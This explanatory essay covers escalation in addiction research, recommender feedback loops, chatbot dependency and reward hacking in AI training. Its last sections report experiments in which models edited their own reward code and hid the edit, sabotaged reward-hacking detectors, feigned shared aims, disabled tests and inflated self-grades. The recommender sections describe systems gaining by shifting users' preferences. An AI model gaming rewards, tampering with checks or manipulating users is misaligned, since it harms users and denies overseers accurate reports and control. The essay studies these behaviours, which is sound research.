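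If escalation starts this way, what people do around cues before the drug is available is a better early sign than what they say about it. Asking whether they enjoy the drug more would miss the change, and asking whether they want it more might not help much. Ramborger and colleagues measured this behaviour in rats by filming them for 15 minutes before each session, while the levers were still out of reach. They counted how often each rat put its nose where the cocaine lever would appear, per metre walked. Rats that scored high on this count and moved around a lot during the last short sessions later took more cocaine in the first two weeks of six-hour access. By the third week, the other rats had caught up.

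Whether a rat became more or less active after a test dose was unrelated to its intake. From this, Ramborger and colleagues conclude that cue-driven wanting, rather than tolerance, causes escalation. The experiment can't fully support that conclusion, because it measured tolerance to cocaine's effect on movement, not on mood or reward thresholds, and so didn't test the form of tolerance that matters most to Koob's theory. The link between approaching the lever and taking cocaine is also only a correlation, and they acknowledge that stress, habit and the growth of craving during breaks could all have made the rats approach the lever more.

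Allostasis and sensitisation have different implications for breaks. In the toy model, a longer gap between sessions gives the rat's mood more time to recover, so it escalates less. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, a gap can reveal sensitisation as tolerance fades. Ramborger and colleagues found that rats that had moved to six-hour sessions approached the lever more after a weekend without cocaine than after a single night. Robinson and Berridge also report that rats allowed short binges separated by pauses show more addiction-like behavior than rats with six hours of continuous access, even though they spend less of the day taking the drug. A break may therefore restore a person's mood but still leave her more easily tempted.

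Both theories may be partly right, since Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to escape distress. Recent work has extended their theory. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) reviews experiments in which rats that had received morphine or heroin later worked harder for cocaine. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) describes the theory as useful but incomplete, because it leaves out how people respond to frustration when they can't get the drug.

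### A learning signal that never reaches zero

It is possible to get escalation from learning alone, with no change in mood and no sensitisation. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, starts from a standard RL method in which a learner estimates how much future reward each situation leads to and corrects the estimate as it goes. Say the learner moves from situation k to situation l and receives a reward R(l). Its error is

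δ = γᵈ[R(l) + V(l)] − V(k).

V is the learner's estimate of the future reward from a situation. The factor γᵈ, with γ between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that take a longer time d to arrive. The learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction η of the error:

V(k) ← V(k) + ηδ.

When an outcome is better than expected, δ is positive and the estimate goes up. Once the estimate is right, δ is zero and learning stops. Brief bursts of dopamine seem to carry a signal much like δ, and they fade when an animal fully expects a reward.

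Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, however much the user expected it. Redish models this by adding a surge D that learning can't cancel:

δ = max{γᵈ[R(l) + V(l)] − V(k) + D(l), D(l)}.

The error is now never smaller than D, so every dose counts as better than expected and the estimated value of taking the drug keeps rising.

This example shows how slowly the process works. It assumes an immediate reward of 1 that leads to no further reward, the surge of 0.025 that Redish used, and a made-up learning rate of 0.1. The learner picks each option with probability proportional to its estimated value. The last column shows how often it picks the drug over an alternative that it correctly values at 2.

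| Times received | Estimated value of an ordinary reward | Estimated value of the drug | Chance of picking the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 36 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 37% |
| 436 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 63% |

For the first few dozen doses, an observer who saw only the learner's choices would have no reason to suspect the drug, which looks like any other decent reward. The difference shows in the learning signal, δ. By the hundredth reward, δ is close to zero for an ordinary reward but still 0.025 for the drug. Redish cites an experiment in which both cocaine and its cue still raised dopamine in trained rats, as his model predicts.

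The model also predicts that users become less sensitive to price, because a given price matters less as the drug's value to them grows. Paying people to stay off a drug, for example with vouchers, should therefore work best early on.

Redish thinks it highly unlikely that a drug's value grows without limit, since the brain adapts to repeated doses. When he ran a version of the model in which every dose made dopamine 1 per cent less effective, the values stayed finite and the learner behaved much as before. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) objects more broadly that models like this treat addiction as a faulty error signal and may leave out much of what addicted people go through. The model is best taken as proof that a small, constant bias in learning is enough to produce a slide, not that most addictions work this way.

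### Could the user have agreed to it?

In all three accounts, the user ends up somewhere he may never have wanted to go. The economists Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, showed that a person could also get there on purpose. Their consumer has stable preferences and plans ahead. What she gets out of a drug depends on how much she takes now, c, and on a stock S built up by past use, which fades at a rate a:

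dS/dt = c − aS.

A large stock of past consumption makes a person's life worse but the next dose more attractive. If the second effect is strong enough, taking more today leads them to take more tomorrow. This happens more easily in people who care less about the future, but Becker and Murphy show that it doesn't require unusual impatience.

There can then be a level of the stock, S*, at which her use would stay constant but from which any small departure grows. If S₀ is her stock at the start, her stock at time t is

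S(t) = S* + (S₀ − S*)e^(λt),

where λ is the rate at which the gap grows. Suppose λ is 10 per cent a month and she starts 1 per cent above S*. She will be 2.7 per cent above it after ten months, 11 per cent above it after two years and at double the level in just under four. If she had started 1 per cent below, her use would have dwindled to nothing.

A user who foresaw the whole path of her escalation and preferred it to every alternative available to her has not been caught in a slide, even though her case looks the same from outside. In a slide, she would have refused the end at the start. The way to tell the two apart is to ask a new user how much she expects to be using in five years, and whether she is content with that.

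There is some evidence that smokers take future prices into account. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier tests of the theory gave fragile results, but that people smoked less after a state announced a future rise in cigarette tax. A smoker who wishes she could stop would also have a reason to cut down before the price goes up, so this doesn't show that smokers accept where their smoking is taking them.

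Becker and Murphy also predicted that users of a highly addictive drug would split into two groups, with many using little or none, many using a lot and few in between. The rats in de Guglielmo and colleagues' study split this way. Since rats presumably don't plan their cocaine use weeks in advance, the split is evidence that past use increases present use, but not that users foresee the escalation.

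### Quitting, and choosing something else

In *Addiction and Choice*, the psychologist Heyman (2013) rejects the usual idea that addicts take drugs compulsively. He accepts that addiction has a biological basis, but points out that voluntary actions have one too. In his view, addicts' drug use is disordered but still influenced by its benefits and drawbacks. He argues that addiction grows out of the ordinary rules by which people choose, including melioration, the habit of taking whichever option is more rewarding now.

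His best evidence is how often people quit. *The addiction paradox*, in Science News, reports that studies of clinic patients tend to find high relapse rates, while surveys of the general population do not. Clinics mostly see people who couldn't quit without help. A reanalysis of four national U.S. surveys found that people gave up drugs at all ages, for reasons such as marriage, fear of arrest, drug prices and health.

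Heyman also argues that, after an initial period of heavy use, further use doesn't affect a person's chance of quitting. If 15 per cent of those still addicted quit each year, for example, half will have quit within about four years and 80 per cent within ten. One would expect the rate to fall over time, if only because the people who find it easiest to quit leave the group first. A constant rate would count against any theory in which every extra dose makes quitting harder, as it does in Redish's model when values grow without limit.

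Most people who try a drug never become addicted. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4 per cent of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop problems. They accept that addicts make choices and can often resist, but they still call the urge compulsive because it distorts those choices and keeps coming back. Someone who has three urges a day and resists 99 in 100 will give in about once a month. Much of the dispute over whether addiction is compulsive is about what the word should mean. Both sides agree that addicts respond to incentives, but they disagree about how much stronger an addict's temptations are than other people's.

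Rats, too, will often choose another reward over cocaine. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose eight times a day between a cocaine injection and 20 seconds of drinking saccharin-sweetened water. Before choosing, the rats sampled each option twice. Overall, 94 per cent preferred the sweet water. They still preferred it when the researchers raised the cocaine dose sixfold, made the rats wait up to 18 seconds for the drink, or quadrupled the number of lever presses required for each reward.

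The most telling result came from 11 rats that had already escalated. Over three weeks with six-hour access, their intake had risen from about 7 to 26 milligrams of cocaine a day. After ten days of choosing between cocaine and sweet water, none of them preferred cocaine. Ahmed, who had helped discover escalation in 1998, also co-authored this study. The rats in the 1998 experiment had no sweet water available during their sessions.

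Lenoir and colleagues take their results to mean that intense sweetness may itself be addictive. The results also show that how much of a drug an animal takes when it has no alternative is a poor guide to its preferences. This doesn't refute Redish's model, in which the learner will also choose an alternative that is good enough. But that learner would have to value sweet water very highly to keep choosing it after weeks of heavy cocaine use. The results also don't mean that an addict will quit when offered something better, because the animals could get sweet water at once, in the same box and for the same effort as cocaine, while a better job or a happier marriage takes more time and effort to get.

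### What applies to other learners

Escalation doesn't require a drug. Robinson and Berridge report that gambling cues set off unusually strong reactions in the reward circuits of compulsive gamblers, much as drug cues do in drug users. Uncertainty seems to make cues more attractive. Rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that is followed by a reward every time. A wristband that buzzed only on some evenings might therefore keep its wearer pacing longer than one that buzzed whenever she reached 10,000 steps.

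Repeated access matters for any learner that changes a little with each reward, including an AI model during training. Two models might look the same after ten chances to cheat, as the drug and the ordinary reward do in the table, but differ a lot after a thousand. A model could also learn to associate cheating with certain cues, which requires no craving. If cheating has worked only where an automated grader checks the answers, signs of such a grader might be enough to make the model cheat.

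The idea of a moving reference point partly applies to AI training. Under the RL method in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, training stops reinforcing a cheat once it is too common to beat the average reward, which makes it more like food than like cocaine in Redish's model. But if the model could set its own score, the rollouts with the highest self-assigned scores would always beat the average, and training would favour ever higher scores until they reached a ceiling.

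Withdrawal has no obvious counterpart in language models. A rat's reward threshold stays high overnight, and the rat starts the next session worse off. A language model's weights normally stay fixed between training updates, so it builds up no deficit between tasks. It also has no stress hormones, and no outside chemical raises its learning signal. Researchers have applied addiction tests to people's social media use and have let language models place bets, but a high score or a reckless bet can come from a different mechanism than the one in a cocaine user's brain. Wanting is even harder to separate from liking in a model. Researchers can count how often a model pursues a reward, but they have no equivalent of the lip-licking that is taken as a sign of liking in rats.

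## Do recommender systems and chatbots move people by small steps?

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each person, usually by predicting what they will click on or watch. Every click gives it more data for the next prediction, so it adapts to its user, unlike the lever in the cocaine experiments, which worked the same way however the rat used it. The system's reward signal is clicks and watch time, which stand in for what people value.

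### The feedback loop

Suppose a man clicks on a video about a football transfer. The system records the click and shows him more football. He learns the players' names, so the next transfer story means more to him, and he clicks more often. The system then trains on those clicks as if he had always been this interested in football.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, turned this loop into a model. A user's interest in a topic is a number μ, which is positive if she likes the topic and negative if she doesn't. When the system shows her an item on it, she clicks with probability

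φ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)).

Each time she sees the item, her interest rises by a small amount δ if she clicks and falls by δ if she doesn't. The average change is therefore δ(2φ(μ) − 1), which is positive if she is more likely than not to click.

The table shows a user who starts with a slight interest of 0.2. It uses a δ of 0.01, the top of the range in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, and assumes her interest changes by exactly the average amount each time.

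| Times shown | Interest | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 200 | 0.54 | 63% |
| 400 | 1.37 | 80% |
| 600 | 2.90 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 6.79 | 99.9% |

No single click changes the chance of the next one by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Suppose she also starts with an interest of 0.1 in gardening, which gives her a 52 per cent chance of clicking on a gardening video. If the system shows her only her favourite topic, she never sees a gardening video, so her interest in gardening stays at 0.1. Her chances of clicking on the two topics start less than 3 percentage points apart and end up 47 points apart.

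Luck also matters. With random clicks, about 2 in 100 users who start at 0.2 would drift into disliking the topic instead. A user who starts at exactly zero is as likely to end up hating it as loving it.

Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders, each showing a user five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 rounds. Four soon narrowed to showing the same five items every round. The fifth picked items at random, and the user's interests still drifted apart, but much more slowly. The best remedies they found were to keep recommending some items at random and to keep adding new ones.

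All this assumes that clicking strengthens an interest without limit. Jiang and colleagues also analysed a simpler version in which interest changes from μ to (1 + k)μ + b each time. If k is positive, interest generally still changes without limit. If k is between −2 and 0, it settles at −b/k. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, for example, it settles at 1 however many videos the user sees. k is negative if people get bored. Whether the small steps add up therefore depends on whether exposure strengthens or weakens an interest, which can only be determined with data from real people.

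### Why a system can gain by changing its users

In this model, the drift in taste is a side effect of showing people what they like. But drift can also raise a system's score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

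An incentive like this can exist without having any effect. A system that learns only from its latest prediction cannot directly learn that changing a user improves its later results. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden and looked for changes in training that would reveal it.

In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner plays a game against its own past self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round and one that never cooperates averages −½, but a learner trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training that is what happened. The researchers then added a tuning method that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners often cooperated,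 although nobody had changed the reward. Those that had cooperated in earlier rounds tended to have higher scores when the method picked which ones to copy.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which seeing a story always made readers more interested in similar ones. The tuning method made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift earlier and further. This extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of their environment so that none benefited from its own past actions. This largely fixed the problem in the game but not on the news site.

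Companies could reveal a hidden incentive in a similar way without meaning to manipulate users. If engineers try several versions of a recommender and keep the one whose users are most engaged after three months, they select for effects that take three months to appear, even if each version was trained only to get the next click.

Some developers use RL to train recommenders directly for long-term engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared this kind of recommender with one that looks only one step ahead. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that suited what they expected to see, and some preferences made users more predictable and so easier to engage. The table gives the total value of what each recommender showed them, judged in three ways.

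| Recommender | By users' preferences at the time | By their initial preferences | By the preferences they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss that would matter to a company that depends on advertising. Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they say that not every real setting will do so. The results therefore show that the incentive can lead to manipulation, but not that it does on any actual platform.

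### Whose preferences count?

The last two columns of the table measure a recommender against preferences its users no longer have, which may not be fair to those users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos. If the system shows him one anyway, he rates it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is positive by the third video.

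They also proved a more general result for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If a changed user yields even slightly more reward per step than the system could ever get by leaving him unchanged, then a system that plans far enough ahead will change him. For example, if the system loses 100 points by changing him but then gains an extra half point per step, the total gain exceeds the loss after 200 steps.

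Making the system plan less far ahead would protect Bob, but it can make other problems worse. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only a short way ahead will use it, while one that plans further may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead.

Judging everything by a person's initial preferences also protects Bob, but it fails other people. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses his unhealthy thoughts. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those thoughts, even if he would have come to question them later. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition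 would push him into that life and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and find a serious flaw in each. The most cautious rule allows the system to influence a person only if every version of that person, before and after the influence, would prefer the result to having no system. In Bob's case, this rule requires the system to do nothing.

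The definition of a slide has the same difficulty, because it depends on what the chooser would have refused at the start. If Charlie would have refused to give up his unhealthy thoughts, and a therapist gently changed his mind over a year, the change counts as a slide. But it isn't reward capture, because it presumably served his goal of feeling better.

### What the platforms recommend

Critics have long accused YouTube of leading viewers towards extreme politics one recommendation at a time. This is hard to check from viewing records alone, because someone who watches far-right videos may have chosen them or followed recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues separated the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), using automated accounts that copied real people's viewing.

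The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of American desktop users, most of them from people who watched far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

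On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content, and the recommendations did not become more extreme over the 60 videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to copying a moderate person's viewing. The sidebar stopped reflecting their old habits within about 30 videos. The homepage changed more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 videos.

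This is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 was not leading people with extreme tastes to still more extreme videos. It covers only half of the feedback loop, though, because bots have no tastes for videos to change. The people whose histories the bots copied might have acquired their tastes from years of earlier recommendations, some from before 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend borderline content less. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and had no data from phones.

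A newer audit of TikTok found that how strongly it reinforces an interest depends on the topic. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 automated accounts for 10 or 16 days in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model read each video's description and audio transcript, then decided whether the account should skip the video or watch, like and bookmark it. Accounts assigned an interest in cooking soon got plenty of cooking videos. Those assigned vaccines or climate change got much less of the content they were set up to seek, because TikTok steered them towards neutral videos. But TikTok strongly reinforced an interest in US politics, and over time showed more left-leaning political videos.

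An earlier audit that Pecher and colleagues cite found that during the 2024 presidential election, TikTok pushed right-leaning videos even to accounts that had started with left-leaning ones. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the country may explain the leftward drift they saw instead. If so, the algorithm's apparent steady push may partly reflect a change in what people post and watch.

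TikTok's feed adapts quickly to a user's interests. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research in which the feed often amplified content matching those interests within 200 recommendations, and other research in which the median user watched about 90 videos a day. At that rate, 200 recommendations would take two or three days. These figures don't measure how quickly the feed changes a user's interests.

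### Do recommendations change minds?

To test the other half of the loop, researchers have to show real people different recommendations and measure what they think afterwards. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that did this, with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants used a copy of YouTube and watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. Some people always got two from each side, while others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't.

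The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Opinions barely changed, and most effects on them were too small to distinguish from zero. Both exceptions were in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 toward the conservative end, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and it also found little effect on opinions.

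The average viewing time was 23 minutes, which can be long enough to change opinions. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of persuasion experiments in the journal that published theirs and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Many of those experiments did change opinions. In their own studies, whether moderates first saw a liberal or a conservative video affected their opinions more than the slant of the later recommendations did. Their method could therefore detect persuasion, and they found little that was due to the algorithm.

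Slanted recommendations held people's attention in some cases but not others. In one experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed on the site about 7 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. In another, moderates who began with a conservative video left about 5 minutes sooner when they were slanted. A system trained to maximise watch time might therefore learn to slant recommendations for some people and not others.

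These experiments can't rule out a small effect that builds up. The first three could reliably detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04 on the opinion scale. Suppose a daily session shifts a viewer's opinion by 0.002, which is far too little to detect. Right after one session, the shift is the same size whether or not it will last. If every shift lasts, she will have moved 0.2 after 100 days, or a fifth of the way across the scale. If half of her accumulated shift fades before the next session, she will never get beyond 0.004.

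Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite longer studies that tracked the same people's real viewing over many months and found that their consumption of radical YouTube videos did not rise on average. An average could still hide a small group whose viewing escalated, as cocaine use did in most rats given six-hour access, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups. But the claim that YouTube radicalises its users in general has little support, at least since 2019.

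### Is heavy use an addiction?

Recommendations could also change how much people use a platform, whether or not their opinions change. Researchers often measure social media addiction with questionnaires adapted from ones about drugs, which ask about symptoms such as withdrawal and relapse. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) instead tested for three features found in established addictions: unusually strong wanting, a gap between wanting and liking, and continued effort for a reward after it has become less enjoyable.

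In Gunschera and colleagues' first experiment, 95 people repeatedly decided whether to exert effort to earn time on TikTok or, in another session, on Netflix. The researchers used these decisions to estimate each person's general willingness to work for the reward, which they treated as a measure of wanting. Wanting was about the same for both platforms, but people liked TikTok less, so the gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok. In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, by contrast, the gap opens because wanting grows.

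The second experiment compared 122 people who said they were addicted to TikTok with 113 who did not. The first group did not want TikTok detectably more than the second. When Gunschera and colleagues removed the colour and sound, people enjoyed TikTok much less, and the researchers found no sign that the self-described addicts were less sensitive to the change.

These results count against the claim that TikTok works on the brain like cocaine. They are weaker evidence on whether some people have become unusually drawn to it. The data on wanting were only about 1.5 times as likely if the two groups were the same as if they differed, which is barely evidence of no difference. One session also can't show whether a person wants TikTok more than she did two years ago, or how strongly she feels the urge when her phone buzzes during dinner.

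People can slide into heavy use without being addicted. Participants worked about as hard for TikTok as for Netflix, even though they enjoyed TikTok less. If someone watches TikTok at home every evening because it is already on her phone, even though she enjoys Netflix more, she is making a comfort choice that requires no unusual craving.

### Chatbots that act like friends

A chatbot can adapt to its user more closely than a video feed can, and it can act as if it cares about the relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects people over four weeks. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal numbers while it runs. Adding their pattern to Llama-3.1-70B made it joke, express feelings, claim personal experiences and show interest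 in the user's life, while subtracting the pattern made it cold and formal. They created five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 as the model's normal behaviour.

They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions, and the participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. Some discussed personal and emotional topics, and others politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

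At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to like the warm chatbots less and the cold ones more. But sadness when conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of wanting, rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warmer ones. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by their chatbot.

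This looks like the pattern in Robinson and Berridge's theory, but most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot. That sadness may not reflect craving, since people can be sad to say goodbye to a colleague whose company they never craved. The study also set how often people talked to the chatbot, so it couldn't show whether they would have chosen to use it more and more, as the rats chose to take more and more cocaine.

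Kirk and colleagues report that 23 per cent of participants showed signs of forming a dependency, meaning that they wanted the chatbot more over time but liked it less. About a quarter would show this pattern if people's ratings changed at random, because wanting and liking can each rise or fall, giving four possible combinations. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one.

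Repeated contact seems to have mattered. After a month with a warm chatbot, people were more interested in having an AI companion in future than those who had a cold one, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also believed slightly more strongly that AI systems are really conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on either measure a month later. This fits the idea that small effects add up, but people in the month-long trial had also talked to a chatbot much more recently when they answered, which could explain some of the difference.

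Talking to warm chatbots for a month did not measurably improve people's loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being compared with talking to cold ones. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference seems to come from the political conversations helping people rather than the emotional ones harming them.

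Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of short, separate conversations. These ratings would reflect the 11-point advantage of warmth in the first conversation but not its decline to 4 points by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be warmer, with the typical 2025 model at about +0.3 on their scale. People liked the warmest version less than the moderately warm one, so training on ratings would probably not push models to the extreme. But people found a setting of about +0.5 most engaging, and they also became most attached at that setting.

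## Do AI models trained on rewards move from small cheats to large ones?

Developers train language models with several reward signals, including users' ratings, automated tests and grades from other models. All of these signals have flaws, and a chatbot that earns high ratings by flattering its users is reward hacking in a mild way. Flattery usually does little harm, so it may be reasonable for a developer to leave it for later, unless mild cheating makes serious cheating more likely.

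### From flattery to editing the score

In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models trained on rewards move from small cheats to large ones. They built a series of training environments in which a model could earn reward by cheating, each allowing worse cheating than the one before. In the earliest, the model could echo the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared finished. Finally, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own training code, including the part that set its reward. They observed the model in this last environment but never trained it there.

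The model edited its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. In seven of those trials, it also took steps to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. If that model's true rate had been 3 in 100,000, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no attempts, so the training series probably made tampering at least 45 times as likely.

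The comparison between the two models is good evidence that training on small cheats can lead to larger ones. When the researchers trained the model to stop flattering people, the first cheat in the series, it tampered much less, though still more than the model that had never been through the series. Adding general training in harmlessness made no significant difference.

The researchers made cheating easy, however. They told the model that it was in training, gave it a hidden scratchpad to plan in and deliberately rewarded dishonesty. They also ordered the environments by severity, so the model didn't have to progress from one cheat to the next on its own. And 1 in 730 is a low rate, though it would matter more if training continued in an environment where tampering works, because each success would earn full reward and make the next attempt more likely.

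*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar result for models trained to imitate examples of low-harm cheating. These models went on to cheat in situations where cheating required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The essay calls this "some evidence" and notes that the models' awareness of being tested may have affected the result.

### Cheating as a sign of something worse

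In Denison's experiment, each environment resembled the next. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, asked whether cheating on programming tasks would spread to misconduct unrelated to passing tests. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on coding tasks that had known loopholes and that Anthropic had used to train its products.

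The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on every test of misconduct, although nobody had rewarded the behaviour these tests measured. It cooperated with fictional attackers, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

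Several kinds of misconduct appeared together rather than escalating gradually, as if the model's representation of itself had changed. A model learns from its original training text that people who cheat on tests are often dishonest in other ways, so reinforcing the cheating may also reinforce other dishonest traits.

If this explanation is right, the effect of learning to cheat depends partly on whether the cheating is allowed. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this with a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they added a line to the training prompt telling the model that the shortcut was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, and did so almost every time it could, but other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. On this explanation, the technique works because a model that takes a permitted shortcut is still doing what it was told, much as a poker player who bluffs is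 still playing by the rules.

Permitting the shortcut leaves the developer with a model that is very good at cheating and must be relied on to stop once the permission is gone. Permission is most useful for loopholes the developer hasn't found. If the developer instead forbids the shortcut but the scorer still rewards it, training will reward the rollouts in which the model disobeyed.

Ordinary safety training was a less reliable remedy in the same study. After training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have thought the problem was solved. But the model still misbehaved when it carried out longer tasks by itself as an agent.

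### Where the first cheat comes from

Both experiments started by giving the model an easy opportunity to cheat, or documents about how to do it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed how a developer could introduce cheating by accident. The model is given a few numbers and must combine them by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file holds the test. It can edit both, so it can pass the test without solving the puzzle. The researchers can check exactly whether it solved the puzzle, but the reward depends only on the test.

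Only two of the eight models that went straight into RL learned to cheat. The other six just got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then followed the common practice of first training models on solutions from a stronger one, in this case OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and those solutions passed too. They made up about 1.2 per cent of the final set, fewer than 200 in all.

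Models that had resisted cheating trained on this set and then went through RL. They started RL with a cheating rate close to zero, but several learned to cheat within 100 training steps. In the final evaluation, the worst model cheated on more than 96 per cent of problems. As cheating spread, some models stopped improving at the real task, and others stopped producing correct solutions they had found earlier. The cheating also carried over to coding problems outside the puzzle.

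The developer's part in this looks like a series of small, reasonable steps. It is sensible to learn from a stronger model and to keep only the solutions that pass, and a set of examples that is almost 99 per cent honest looks clean. The models' behaviour is harder to describe as gradual, because they went from an honest solution to disabling the test with no milder cheat in between. The examples seem to have taught a particular method of cheating. One model that had seen them almost always switched off the check, while another that discovered cheating by itself during RL changed the puzzle to suit an answer it could reach.

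Not every model showed this effect. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated after training on the same examples, and the cheating rate of some smaller models stayed below 20 per cent. In a further experiment with smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that were cheats. Cheating took off later with a 5 per cent share than with 10 or 20 per cent. A low share of bad examples therefore delays cheating but often does not prevent it.

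### Models that grade themselves

A model can also learn reward capture without learning lesser cheats first, if it has access to the reward. In Africa and Ting's self-grading experiments, one group of models received an outside grade as their reward. A second group graded their own answers, but their reward was still the outside grade. A third group graded their own answers and received those grades as their reward. The second and third groups had the same instructions, so any difference between them came from the reward.

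The self-rewarded models gave their summaries an average grade of about 0.95 out of 1, but their accuracy was about 0.05. Models with an outside grade reached an accuracy of about 0.20. But the models whose self-grades earned them nothing also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55. More than half of the self-rewarded models' final gap of 0.92 may therefore have been ordinary overconfidence, with the reward causing the rest.

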